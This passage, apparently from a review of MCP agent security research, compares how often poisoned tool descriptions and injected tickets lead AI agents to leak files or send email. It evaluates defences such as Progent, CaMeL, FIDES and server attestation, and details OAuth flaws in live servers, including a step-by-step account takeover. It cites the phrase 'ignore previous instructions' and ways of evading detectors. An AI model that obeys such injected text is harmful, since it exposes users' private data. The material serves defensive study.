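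The researchers' explanation is that a tool result is the newest text in the context, while a tool description is one of many and must specify when the model should act. The older InjecAgent texts lacked such a condition. The explanation is plausible, but the two sets of texts also differ in other ways. Adding only a condition to the InjecAgent texts would have been a better test.

*Breaking the Protocol* (2026) reports that attacks from older agent benchmarks succeed 7 to 15 percentage points more often through MCP. For AgentDojo, it compares a success rate of 38.7% through MCP with an earlier figure of "<25%". The earlier figure is so imprecise that it is hard to attribute the difference to MCP rather than to the models or the test set-up.

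### What the host adds

A host could reject a poisoned description before the model reads it, or block the harmful call afterwards. In November 2025, Huang, Huang and colleagues compared seven hosts, which they call clients (*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, 2026). They connected each host to a hostile server on their own machine and tried four attacks: reading secret files, logging the user's other tool calls, creating a link with a disguised destination, and downloading and running a script.

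The researchers rated an outcome safe if the host or model prevented the attack, partial if the attack ran with warnings or limits, and unsafe if it succeeded undetected.

| Host | Model | Secret files | Logging | Disguised link | Script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Cline | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok Code Fast 1 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
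| Continue | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Langflow | Claude Opus 4 | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |
| Cursor | Several, by default setting | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

Of the 28 outcomes, 16 were safe, 7 partial and 5 unsafe. The study describes individual refusals but gives no refusal rate. Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. Their test can't establish this because the clients didn't all use the same model. Some safe outcomes also depended on the model. The file attack failed in Claude Desktop, Cline and Continue because Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to read the files.

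Claude Desktop, Continue and Claude Code provide the best evidence that the host affects the outcome, because they used the same model and still differed on three of the four attacks. But each combination of host and attack has only one verdict, so chance could explain some of these differences. The script attack is also a weaker test of whether a poisoned description can trigger the action by itself, because Cursor and Cline ran the script "when explicitly instructed".

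Five of the seven hosts did not check tool descriptions automatically, and the other two checked them only partially. Claude Desktop and Cline showed all arguments in their approval dialogs, but users had to scroll sideways to read long ones.

Shaikh and Montaruli isolated the effect of software around the model more carefully by running the same models and scenarios through every framework where possible. Nine of the twelve set-ups had average success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, and none of the frameworks inspected descriptions for hostile instructions. The other three differed for technical reasons:

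- AG2 had a rate of 4.6% because it rarely completed the outgoing calls that the attacks required.
- Pydantic AI had a rate of 16.6% because it rejects two tools with the same name, which blocked scenarios where the hostile server copied an honest tool's name.
- smolagents had a rate of 34.4%. It presents tools to the model as program code, which the researchers believe makes attacks easier.

Although the averages are similar, the rates for individual models differ more between set-ups. Llama 4 Maverick's rate varied by 36.5 percentage points across the nine similar set-ups. A framework can therefore affect a model's resistance even if nobody designed it as a defence.

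The host matters most for changed-definition attacks because it could detect the change before loading the new description. Once the description is loaded, the model is in the same position as with any other poisoned tool. None of the frameworks compared new descriptions with earlier ones. Shaikh and Montaruli's published breakdown gives no separate success rate for these attacks or for injection through ordinary tool results.

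The researchers sent five reports of their findings to the organisations behind four projects, which rejected them all. The maintainers of MCP's development kit replied that the host should protect against changed definitions by reviewing tool calls. LangChain replied that its library is supposed to pass descriptions on exactly as the server provides them. Microsoft pointed out that the documentation for its AutoGen framework describes MCP servers as trusted.

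Microsoft's position is reasonable for servers that a company has vetted itself. It is less reasonable for Ana's converter, because she may never see the description that the model reads. In a changed-definition attack, she also decides to trust the server before the hostile text exists.

### Whether capable models are more susceptible

Wang and colleagues found that more capable models were often easier to attack, and argue that this is because they follow instructions better. Their most direct test used Qwen3 models, which can run with or without step-by-step reasoning:

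| Qwen3 model | Attack success without reasoning | Attack success with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 14.0% | 41.8% |
| 14B | 5.1% | 27.1% |
| 32B | 23.7% | 58.5% |
| 235B | 17.2% | 50.6% |

Reasoning increased the attack success rate at every model size. Size had no consistent effect, although the 14B model was more resistant than the 8B model and the 235B model more resistant than the 32B model. The test shows that reasoning made these models more susceptible, but not that better instruction-following was the cause.

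Zhang and colleagues also found that stronger models were more vulnerable, which they attribute to the models' skill at using tools and following instructions. Attacks on weaker models may fail partly because a model that struggles to call tools will also struggle to carry out an attack.

The July 2026 results do not follow this pattern. Attack success rates were below 2% for Anthropic's newer models, compared with 12.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 14.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For Mistral's models, the rate rose from 21.6% for Mistral Large 2 to 43.7% for Mistral Large 3. Shaikh and Montaruli consider safety training by the provider the most likely explanation, but they did not test it.

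Better models may help against persuasive tool descriptions without fixing weaknesses in how tools are registered. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) studied WebMCP, a related system through which websites offer tools to AI agents. It measured how often two older models (GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and three newer ones (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) called a malicious tool. Two attacks that exploited the way WebMCP registers tools still succeeded in 94% and 100% of cases with the newer models. Several attacks that relied on the wording of descriptions became less effective, with the success rate of one falling from 35% to 17%.

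### How the test conditions affect the results

All of these success rates assume that the user has already connected a hostile server or that hostile text has reached the model. They don't measure how likely that is. The three main studies of tool poisoning also differ in how closely they resemble everyday use:

| Condition | Wang and colleagues | Huang and colleagues | Shaikh and Montaruli |
|---|---|---|---|
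| Tool calls | Recorded but not carried out | Carried out in finished applications | Carried out, although the hostile server's tools returned dummy answers |
| Approval | No user to refuse a call | Researchers answered the dialogs | No user to refuse a call |
| Attack texts | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Grading | By the model's chosen tool and arguments | By the researchers' judgement | Automatic, with 1,259 transcripts checked by hand |
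| Host's own defences | None beyond a basic MCP set-up | Those of each application | Those of each framework |

MCPTox used only the tool lists of its 45 real servers, so a server might have rejected some of the calls that counted as successes. In some cases, success meant only that the model chose to read a private key, without sending it anywhere.

Automatic approval probably raises the measured rates, since an attentive user could refuse some of the calls. *When the Manual Lies* (2026), a benchmark of 32 cases with altered descriptions, also assumes that the agent may run any tool it selects. Shaikh and Montaruli note that the benchmark found success rates near 100% for GPT-4o. Finished hosts with their own defences can also be vulnerable. *MCPSecBench* (2025) tried 17 attack types on three major MCP platforms and found successful attacks on every part of the system it examined. The protections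 it tested worked less than 30% of the time on average.

Fixed attack texts can make models look safer than they are, because a real attacker can rewrite a description until it works. Shaikh and Montaruli cite AdapTools, an attack method that adapts its tools and wording and succeeded 2.13 times as often as fixed attacks. They also acknowledge that models may have seen similar published attacks in training.

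One result from Wang and colleagues fits that concern. Adding an "important" tag, a well-known feature of such attacks, cut the success rate of attacks that change arguments from 47.7% to 6.4% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Adding a different well-known phrase instead, which told the model to ignore previous instructions, raised the rate to 53.7%. The model may have recognised the tag rather than the harmful request.

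Automatic grading seems to have been a smaller problem in the July 2026 study. Two complete runs gave the same verdict for 93.5% of the combinations, and the overall success rate differed by 0.1 percentage points. But the researchers did not measure how often each model completed the user's task without an attack, so a model that rarely calls tools could look resistant.

This may help explain the results for DeepSeek-R1, against which 70.9% of attacks succeeded in MCPTox and 3.6% in the July 2026 study. The two studies used different attacks, tools and definitions of success, and perhaps different versions of the model. A company choosing a model for its own assistant would need to test it with that assistant's tools and check that it still completes ordinary tasks.

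## Experiments with defences that limit calls, track data or verify servers

Even the most resistant model in the July 2026 tests sometimes followed hostile tool descriptions. Several research groups have therefore built checks that work outside the model. Before Ana's assistant sends an email, software can check whether the call is allowed, whether its data may go to that recipient, or whether the server is the one her firm approved.

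Most of the evaluations use the benchmark from *AgentDojo* (2024), in which an agent handles banking, Slack messages, travel and office work while some tool results contain an attacker's instructions. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it. The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal. The benchmark's attacks resemble Ana's hostile ticket, but they don't include poisoned tool descriptions or hostile servers.

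### Policy checks on each call

In Progent, a language model writes rules for the user's task and ordinary software enforces them, as Shi, He and colleagues describe in *Progent* (2025). For Ana's request to summarise the newest ticket and email the summary to Ben, the first policy might be:

```
allow get_ticket
allow send_mail when to == "ben@anasfirm.example"
```

Progent blocks every call that no rule allows, and a rule that forbids a call overrides one that allows it. With the hostile ticket, the process would run as follows:

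1. Before the assistant reads any outside text, a model writes this policy from Ana's request and the list of tools.
2. The assistant requests `get_ticket`. The call matches a rule, so it runs and returns the hostile ticket.
3. A model decides whether the result of such a call could require new rules. It sees Ana's request and the call at this point, but not the ticket.
4. If new rules may be necessary, the model reads the ticket and proposes an update. Suppose the ticket tricks it into adding `read_file` and permission to email an outside address.
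5. An SMT solver, a program that works out whether logical conditions can hold, compares the two policies. It finds calls that only the new policy allows, so the update needs approval.
6. If the approver refuses, the old policy stays in force. Progent blocks the assistant's attempt to read the private file and returns an error message. The assistant can still send its summary to Ben.

If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, Progent applies an update from P to P′ without approval only when

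```
A(P′) ⊆ A(P)
```

An update can therefore remove permissions automatically, but adding them requires approval. A person can decide on each addition, or a fixed setting can accept or refuse them all.

The next table gives attack success rates from AgentDojo and from ASB, another benchmark of attacks through tool results, which covers ten agent scenarios.

| Benchmark and agent's model | Without Progent | With Progent |
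|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| ASB, GPT-4o | 70.3% | 3.9% |
| AgentDojo, Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| AgentDojo, Meta-SecAlign-70B | 4.8% | 0.3% |

On both benchmarks, the GPT-4o agent completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. Progent needs extra model calls to write and update policies, but these results don't include the resulting delay. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

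In these tests, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user, so the 1.0% reflects only how well the policy-writing model resisted hostile text. A policy that never changed after step 1 let 2.5% of attacks succeed. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of updates needed a decision, few enough to review properly. But the zero success rate assumes a careful reviewer, and the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment often approved unsafe requests. Shi and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that exploits users' mistakes, and report that Progent still reduced its success substantially.

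They then moved AgentDojo's tools to MCP servers and connected three agent products and frameworks. The attack success rate with Progent was again about 1%. One of the three used Progent as a proxy between the agent and its servers, which requires no change to the agent's code. A proxy can't check tools built into the agent, such as a command line, because calls to those tools don't pass through it.

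A much simpler defence may provide most of the benefit. AgentDojo's built-in tool filter uses a model to choose the tools needed for the user's request and hides the rest. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculated the filter's results on 76 tasks and found an attack success rate of 6.5%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 69.7% of tasks with the filter and 67.1% with no defence. Shi and colleagues say the same filter harms utility, but the two analyses cover different sets of tasks, so its effect on utility remains uncertain. In Ana's case, the filter would hide `read_file` but still let the agent use `send_mail` to email any recipient.

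### What policy tests miss

Strict rules can also block legitimate work. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested a gateway that allowed payments only to known recipients, on 20 combinations of task and attack from AgentDojo's banking suite. No attack succeeded against either of the 2026 models it tested, even without the gateway. With the gateway, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80% because it blocked one legitimate payment to a new recipient. The gateway also stopped seven calls that the models made at the attacker's direction, so it had some value as a second barrier.

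When a model already resists a benchmark's standard attack text, the benchmark is a weak test of the defence around the model. *Bounded Agents* (2026) avoids this by simulating a fully compromised model. After the agent's first legitimate call, the test software inserts the attacker's call, so the policy check is tested whether or not the model would have followed the attack text. This is a better test of the check itself, but it doesn't estimate how often an attack would reach the check.

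*NOMOS* (2026) compiles an organisation's written policy into checks on tool calls. Without the checks, attacks on AgentDojo's Slack tasks succeeded in 70.5% of cases with a Gemma model and 59.0% with a Llama model. With them, AgentDojo still reported a 10.5% success rate for Llama, although no harmful call had run. These scores need care because AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful when they only change the agent's text or when the agent only attempts them.

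AgentDojo also missed some successful attacks. On the banking tasks, it did not count some injected payments because they went to known recipients. On the office tasks with Llama, its score left out nine deletions that the attacker ordered and that ran.

Across all four suites, only three harmful calls both ran and counted, all in the travel tasks, one with Gemma and two with Llama. In one, the agent emailed the user's passport and card numbers to an address the user had named in the request, which the written policy did not forbid. A similar rule for Ana would allow any email to Ben, including one with customer records that Ben has no right to see.

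### Tracking data with CaMeL

Information-flow tracking labels data and checks the labels before a tool call. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, combines these labels with a strict separation between planning and reading. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that a privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a program for the task. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but can't call tools.

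For Ana's request, the program might look like this in simplified form:

```python
ticket = get_ticket("newest")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this ticket", ticket)
send_mail(to="ben@anasfirm.example", body=summary)
```

The hostile ticket would then have the following effect:

1. The privileged model writes the program before anyone fetches the ticket.
2. An interpreter, the software that executes the program, runs `get_ticket`. It tags the result with its source and the people who may read it.
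3. The quarantined model reads the ticket. If it follows the hostile instruction, it can change the wording of the summary but can't add a line to the program.
4. The interpreter stores the summary with tags that show its origin.
5. Before `send_mail` runs, a policy function checks the call, its arguments and their tags. Ana's request supplied the recipient, and Ben may read the ticket, so the function allows the call.

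The program doesn't read the private code, so the code never enters this process. The attacker can still distort the summary, as they can when Ana approves a plan in advance.

The tags matter more if Ana's request gives the ticket some control over the call. If she asks the assistant to email the file mentioned in the ticket to the customer address given there, the program includes `read_file` and `send_mail`, and the attacker can choose both the file and the address. If the attacker chooses private code, its tag lists only staff at Ana's firm as readers, so the policy function can block the email to an outside address.

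*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all attacks in AgentDojo while completing a comparable share of tasks. Shi and colleagues, however, argue that CaMeL reduces utility and requires developers to change how an agent works internally, whereas their system fits between an existing agent and its tools. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to systems with several agents, says the loss of utility should shrink as models get better at writing code and plans.

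### Labels in FIDES

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe Microsoft's FIDES, which lets the model choose its next step after each result. FIDES gives every piece of data an integrity label (trusted or untrusted) and a confidentiality label. The confidentiality label can be a list of permitted readers. When the agent combines two pieces of data, only people on both lists may read the result. For example:

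```
ticket:             {Ana, Ben, customer}
private code:       {Ana, Ben}
text using both:    {Ana, Ben, customer} ∩ {Ana, Ben} = {Ana, Ben}
```

An email containing the combined text may go to Ben but not to the customer. Similarly, a result is untrusted if any of its inputs is untrusted.

If the planning model reads the ticket, its whole context becomes untrusted, and a policy can then refuse consequential calls such as sending mail outside the firm. To keep the context trusted, FIDES can store the ticket in a variable and show the model only the variable's name. A quarantined model can extract a single value from the ticket, such as a yes or no, in a fixed format that leaves little room for hostile text. The attacker can't get past the label check by rewording the ticket, because every ticket from the public form is untrusted.

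With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. When the researchers turned off the policy checks, attacks succeeded against every planner they tested, including FIDES. Hiding the text is therefore not enough without the checks.

With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. The basic planner reads everything, so its context becomes untrusted early and the policy blocks more of its calls. With the checks off, FIDES completed 6.3% fewer tasks than the basic planner, which suggests roughly how much its additional steps reduce task completion.

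Costa and colleagues assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy, but Ana's currency converter may supply a poisoned one. If the host gives it to the planning model as trusted text, the model may plan a harmful call from the start. The confidentiality labels could still stop private code from being sent outside, but the integrity labels would be wrong.

### Holes and excess labels

Someone also has to assign the first labels correctly. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) addresses the problem with a programming language whose interpreter is formally verified, meaning its developers proved mathematically that it follows its rules. A comparison with CaMeL revealed holes in CaMeL's defences. The researchers tested their own agent only on AgentDojo's banking tasks and had to relax the protection for some kinds of task, but their language requires developers to state each exception explicitly. *CaMeLoT*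 instead adds temporal logic, which can express rules about the order of events, so that software can verify a plan before it runs.

Labels can also spread too far, a problem researchers call label creep. If Ana's assistant reads a private file and later drafts an unrelated reply to a customer, a cautious system labels the reply private because the file is still in the model's context. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs influenced a call and removes the labels of the others. On AgentDojo, it removed more label creep than any of the seven methods it was compared with, although its lead over one of them was not statistically significant. No attack call got past the integrity policy.

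*Sightline* kept the labels of "almost all" the attack pairs. This is a good result for an estimate but weaker than the guarantee of a system that keeps every label. A firm that wants fewer blocked emails would have to accept some risk that the software drops a necessary label.

### Detectors that scan descriptions and results

Detectors examine wording, which policy checks and labels do not cover. A host could scan the converter's description before showing it to the model, or scan each ticket as it arrives. Krakauer and Schaad mention MCP-Scan, MCPScan.ai and Cisco's MCP Scanner among the tools for MCP. These scanners search for known attack patterns, analyse code without running it or follow data while a program runs.

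In the AgentDojo recalculation on 76 tasks, a classifier that stops the agent when it detects a possible injection lowered the attack success rate to 7.9%. But the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack fell from 67.1% to 42.1%, because the classifier often flagged harmless results as attacks. The tool filter let slightly fewer attacks succeed without this loss.

Shi and colleagues tested the same classifier and two others, DataSentinel and LlamaPromptGuard2. All three produced many false alarms and missed many attacks. According to the researchers, detectors work well on text similar to their training data but fail on AgentDojo's text.

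Attackers can also adapt to a detector. Krakauer and Schaad cite work by Hackett and colleagues, who got hostile text past guardrail systems already in use. Krakauer and Schaad give such filters their lowest confidence rating, since an attacker can evade them by changing the encoding or phrasing, without exploiting a bug in the filter's code. A scan may still be worth running to catch copied attacks before Ana installs a server, but a clean result doesn't make the server safe.

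Another defence, spotlighting, puts markers around tool results and tells the model to ignore any instructions between them. It left the attack success rate at 40.2% in the recalculation. In the small banking test of 2026 models, it raised the number of successful attacks on one model from zero to two out of 20. Repeating the user's request after every tool call worked better, with an attack success rate of 25.4%, and also raised the share of completed tasks to 82.9%. Both methods still rely on the model not to follow injected instructions.

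### Attested admission of servers

Server verification addresses attacks in which the tool or its provider differs from what Ana's firm approved. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a system that the author's company, Enclawed, includes in its agent software. Each server publishes a short, pre-signed document that states its identity and the sensitivity of the data it may handle.

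The document needs a web address, so suppose Ana's firm replaces her local mail server with a remote one from the mail provider. The host then does the following:

1. It fetches the document and checks that it describes an MCP server and contains a signature.
2. It looks up the signing key in its own list of trusted keys. The host locks this list after startup in the strict version.
3. It checks that the key has not expired and that its owner may approve servers for the stated sensitivity level.
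4. It verifies the signature.
5. It compares the server's level with the level this connection requires. If the document names particular hosts, the server's address must be among them.
6. Before each tool call, it repeats these checks and looks for the tool on the firm's list for that server.
7. It records its admission decisions in a log in which each entry depends on the previous one, so that later changes are detectable.

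Now the hostile ticket contains an instruction to email private code to an outside address. The code server and the mail server both have valid documents, and `read_file` and `send_mail` are both on the firm's lists because Ana needs them. Every check succeeds and the email goes out. The system would stop the attack only if the instruction required an unapproved tool, such as one that sets up mail forwarding, or a connection to the attacker's own server.

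Metere used a language model to generate 14,378 forged documents and 27,025 different tool names meant to evade the list. The host refused them all. This confirms that the software follows its rules, but the result was predictable because the check on tool names requires an exact match and the model had no trusted signing key. An earlier round of tests was more informative because it showed that an attacker could reuse a valid document on another host, which led to the address check in step 5.

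The evaluation does not measure how often an agent leaks data through a permitted tool, how many ordinary tasks it completes or how much delay the checks add. The example that motivated the design was a connection to Google's Gmail server, but Google publishes no such document, so the host skips the first five steps and relies on a configuration that Enclawed itself signed. In that case, the list of permitted tools provides most of the protection. In the open version of the software, a failed server check produces only a warning, and the host can continue.

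### Signed definitions and Secure MCP

A server that passes these checks can still change its tool descriptions later. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes that providers sign each tool definition together with a version number and the permissions the tool needs. The client stores a hash of the definition that the user approved. If Ana's currency converter later sends a different description, the hash no longer matches and the client asks her to approve the tool again. The client also asks again when it receives a new version number. Bhatt and colleagues released prototype code but no measured results, and they expect the extra checks to slow tool calls.

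Bhatt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a wallpaper tool whose provider changes the server code to search the user's documents, without changing the tool's version number. ETDI would not necessarily detect this, because the signature and hash remain valid if the provider leaves the tool's definition unchanged. An ETDI definition can include a hash of the server's interface, but the code behind the interface can change without affecting that hash.

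They also use the term tool poisoning mainly for tools that impersonate legitimate ones. Signatures can prevent this impersonation, but a provider can still write a hostile instruction into its own tool description and sign it.

Secure MCP, which Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose in *SMCP*, goes further and combines several kinds of control:

- A registry gives every user, agent, server and data source an identity code and a digital credential.
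- The two sides of a connection authenticate each other.
- Each call includes information about who delegated the task, how risky it is and how sensitive the data is.
- A policy engine allows the call, refuses it or allows it on conditions, such as masking part of the result.
- A log links each call to the user and agent behind it.

For Ana's ticket, the policy engine could refuse to send highly sensitive data outside the firm. But the agent fills in the risk and sensitivity fields when it makes a request, and Hou and colleagues do not explain how the system would detect that a ticket had influenced those values. They match these controls to a long list of MCP risks and work through an example, but they had not yet built a reference implementation, so the claim that Secure MCP mitigates these risks is untested.

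### Why the defences can't replace one another

A signature shows who signed something and whether it has changed since. It doesn't show that the signer is honest, and an honest server such as Ana's tracker still passes on whatever strangers write. The defences therefore differ in which attacks they can stop, even when all of them work as designed:

| Attack | Policy check | Data-flow tracking | Server verification |
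|---|---|---|---|
| A ticket asks for private code to go to an outsider | Stops it if a rule limits recipients | Stops it if the code has the right label | No effect |
| A ticket gets customer records into an email to Ben | No effect if Ben is a permitted recipient | Stops it if the label excludes Ben | No effect |
| A stranger's server poses as the firm's mail server | No effect if the call fits the rules | No effect if the host trusts the server | Stops it |
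| An approved server adds a hostile description | Limits the calls that follow | Limits leaks of labelled data | ETDI asks the user again |
| An approved server secretly copies the emails it sends | No effect | Withholds only data the server may not receive | No effect |

The last row is the hardest because the mail server must receive an email to send it, and the host can't see what happens afterwards.

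Supporters of admission control can reply that it is meant to reduce the number of people who can attack from inside a server, not to judge each message. Anyone who persuades Ana to install a package could otherwise write text that her assistant reads as a tool description. Under admission control, an attacker needs a trusted signing key, control of an approved provider or a way to plant text in the data an approved server returns. Metere makes a similar point and leaves misconduct by admitted servers to other controls.

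The strength of this argument depends on what approval requires. Errico and colleagues point out that the MCP registry doesn't review a server's code before listing it and only requires the publisher to prove ownership of a code repository or web domain. If Ana's firm accepted every listed server, it would know who published the currency converter, but verification would exclude very few attackers.

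Signatures and logs also leave evidence. If the converter sends Ana a hostile description with a valid signature, the firm can show which key signed it and stop trusting that key, though the provider could still claim that somebody stole the key. Metere's log records admitted connections and refused tools, but not the tool calls that the host permits. After the ticket attack, it would show that Ana's assistant had connected to an approved mail server, but not that it had emailed the private code. The log in Hou and colleagues' design would also record the permitted call, including the tool, the agent and the user the agent acted for.

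## Measurements of deployed servers and published server code

The experiments so far used servers that researchers wrote or selected, so their results don't show how common a weakness is among servers in real use. To estimate that, researchers have contacted running servers over the internet and analysed the code and listings that developers publish. The headline percentages from these studies range from under 1% to over 90%, largely because the studies count different things.

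### How many live servers ask for a credential

In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for servers with FOFA and Shodan, which index machines connected to the internet. Queries for text typical of MCP, such as `tools/list`, returned 28,715 different pairs of network address and port. A script sent each one the opening message that MCP used before July 2026, and 7,973 replied as an MCP server would. Two researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found one mistake.

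| Credential required | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Anyone who finds one of the 3,233 open servers can list its tools and call them. The potential harm depends on the tools, since a server that only searches public documentation doesn't need a login. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the open servers but did not state its size. Most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. One was a company's server, intended for internal use, that let anyone query more than 5,000 customer records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses. The 40.55% figure is therefore the share of servers that require no login, and how many of them hold private data is unknown.

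The study also counts network addresses rather than separate services, so a company that runs one server at ten addresses could count ten times in the percentages. When the researchers examined 1,118 of the OAuth servers more closely, they removed 387 as duplicates, such as several addresses for the same service.

### Nine OAuth flaws in 119 servers

Zhou and colleagues then tested the sign-in process of 119 OAuth servers. They connected the Copilot assistant in the Visual Studio Code editor to each server and recorded the traffic with Burp Suite, a program for testing web security. Their Burp Suite extension grouped the messages by sign-in, checked for missing protections and sent altered requests to see whether the server would accept them. The researchers inspected the consent pages manually.

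The software raised 379 alerts, of which the researchers confirmed 325 and rejected 54. Every server had at least one confirmed flaw. The counts for the nine types add up to 335 rather than 325, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

| Flaw | What goes wrong | Servers affected, out of 119 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious client registration | An unknown client can register any redirect URI through DCR | 114 |
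| PKCE downgrade | The server accepts requests without a PKCE challenge, or with the weak "plain" method | 81 |
| Consent page bypass | The consent page doesn't show the redirect URI | 72 |
| Open redirect | The server accepts a redirect URI that differs from the registered one | 28 |
| Blind client trust | The server accepts a client identifier that nobody registered | 12 |
| Layer inconsistency | The server requires PKCE from MCP clients but omits it when it requests access to an upstream service | 12 |
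| Nested context pollution | The server follows a return address inside `state` that an attacker can change | 7 |
| Code replay | The server accepts the same authorization code twice | 6 |
| Weak state | The `state` value is missing, fixed or predictable | 3 |

The finding that every server is flawed depends mostly on open dynamic client registration (DCR), which affected 114 of the 119 servers. Whether open DCR is itself a flaw is debatable. A legitimate browser-based assistant has to register a redirect URI on its own domain, and an authorization server with open DCR cannot distinguish an honest developer's unfamiliar domain from an attacker's. An attacker who registers a client still needs a user to click a link and approve the request.

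Zhou and colleagues still have good reasons to count this type of flaw. Seven of the nine CVE IDs (catalogue numbers for publicly known software flaws) they obtained concern it. The redirect URI is also the one detail that could warn the user, and 72 servers didn't display it. Since 114 servers accepted any redirect URI, at least 67 must have had both problems. On those servers, a user could approve the request without learning that the authorization code would go to a stranger's website.

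PKCE downgrade affected 68.1% of the servers, but the risk depends on the client. A client that follows MCP's rules and sends an S256 challenge is still protected against authorization code theft if the server checks the matching verifier, even if the server also accepts requests without a challenge.

One of the paper's examples combines PKCE downgrade with an open redirect. The attacker writes an authorization request without a PKCE challenge, changes the redirect URI to their own website and gets the user to approve the request. An exact check of the redirect URI would have stopped this attack, but requiring PKCE wouldn't have, because the attacker could have put their own challenge in the request. Of the 28 servers with an open redirect, 15 accepted a completely different domain. The other 13 had less serious faults, such as accepting a nonexistent page on the registered site.

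### From an altered return address to a stolen account

One of the servers with nested context pollution let assistants manage database projects, run queries and change a database's structure. It sent users to an upstream service to sign in. The server wrote the waiting client's address into the `state` value of its own request to that service so that it could send each user back to the right place afterwards. It encoded the value but didn't protect it against changes.

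The attack ran as follows:

1. The attacker obtained a genuine sign-in request that the MCP server had generated for the upstream service.
2. The attacker decoded `state`, replaced the client's address with the address of an attacker-controlled website and encoded the value again.
3. The attacker sent the resulting link to a user, who signed in and approved the request on the upstream service's genuine page.
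4. The upstream service returned the user's browser to the MCP server with a valid authorization code. The redirect URI for this step was still the correct one, so the upstream service had nothing to object to.
5. The MCP server read the altered address from `state` and forwarded the user's authorization credentials there.
6. The attacker used them to take over the user's account, which gave access to the server's tools for that user's databases.

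Of the 119 servers, 40 carried routing information such as the return address in `state`, and seven accepted an altered version. A server that trusts an unprotected `requestState` makes the same mistake. Zhou and colleagues recommend that the server keep the return address itself and put only a random reference in `state`. They confirmed the fault on live servers but tested the full attack only in a controlled environment, without taking over any real accounts.

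### Why the 119 servers can't represent all OAuth servers

The researchers could test only servers where their software could register a client automatically, so they started with those that advertised DCR. They then removed most of these as well:

| Reason for removal | Servers removed | Servers left |
|---|---|---|
| Starting number of OAuth servers | | 2,428 |
| Did not advertise DCR | 1,310 | 1,118 |
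| Duplicates | 387 | 731 |
| Required no authentication after all | 32 | 699 |
| Registration didn't work, connection failed or company access rules blocked the test | 573 | 126 |
| Completed the sign-in without any action by the user | 7 | 119 |

The final group makes up 4.9% of the OAuth servers, and how it was selected affects the results. Malicious client registration, the most common flaw, requires DCR, so servers without DCR can't have it. The study therefore doesn't show that 95.8% of all OAuth-based MCP servers allow malicious client registration.

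Company access rules alone excluded 316 servers. Organisations that restrict who may connect probably configure sign-in more carefully than average, so the 119 included servers probably look worse than the rest. Other exclusions may have had the opposite effect. For example, seven excluded servers completed an authorization without asking the user anything, which could be more serious than several of the nine faults.

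The selection also weakens one of the paper's explanations. Zhou and colleagues picked these 1,118 servers because they advertise DCR, then used the fact that all of them advertise it to argue that developers often choose DCR for convenience. Among all the OAuth servers, 46.0% advertised it.

### Tests of the tools on 414 servers

In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026), an independent researcher, tested servers' tools as well as sign-in. Padilla gathered addresses from eleven sources, including package registries, code hosts, MCP directories, internet scanners and public logs of website certificates. Padilla counted a server as confirmed only if it successfully answered MCP's opening message without a credential. Four runs in July 2026 found 640 different servers, and Padilla's software tested 414 of them.

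The software sent tools harmless versions of common attacks, such as text that would change a database query if the server failed to check it. It flagged possible command injection, in which a tool argument runs as a command on the server's machine, on 38 servers, possible server-side request forgery on 29 and possible tool poisoning on 47. Padilla hasn't measured how often these automatic checks are wrong and advises treating the counts as estimates. Stronger evidence comes from the 68 vulnerabilities that Padilla verified by hand and filed as security advisories, 19 of which were public when the paper appeared.

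Even the verified cases differ in the strength of their evidence. For a database flaw, the altered query returned much more data than a normal one, which is hard to explain unless the flaw is real. In a request forgery case, the server took 11.9 seconds to respond when asked to fetch a cloud provider's internal address, compared with 0.3 seconds for the baseline request. Padilla concludes that the server could reach the address, but the delay shows only that it tried, because a firewall that silently drops a connection can also cause a long delay.

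Padilla also reports 687 tools that can run commands on the server's machine "without access controls". The software identified them by their names, descriptions and argument schemas, and sent no commands other than harmless tests. Some may run only inside a locked-down container, as part of a service whose purpose is to execute commands. One server may also offer several of these tools, so the figure doesn't mean that 687 machines are open to attack.

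### Servers that disappeared within three days

The number of confirmed servers varied widely between the runs:

| Date of run | Addresses checked | Servers confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 July | Not recorded | 72 |
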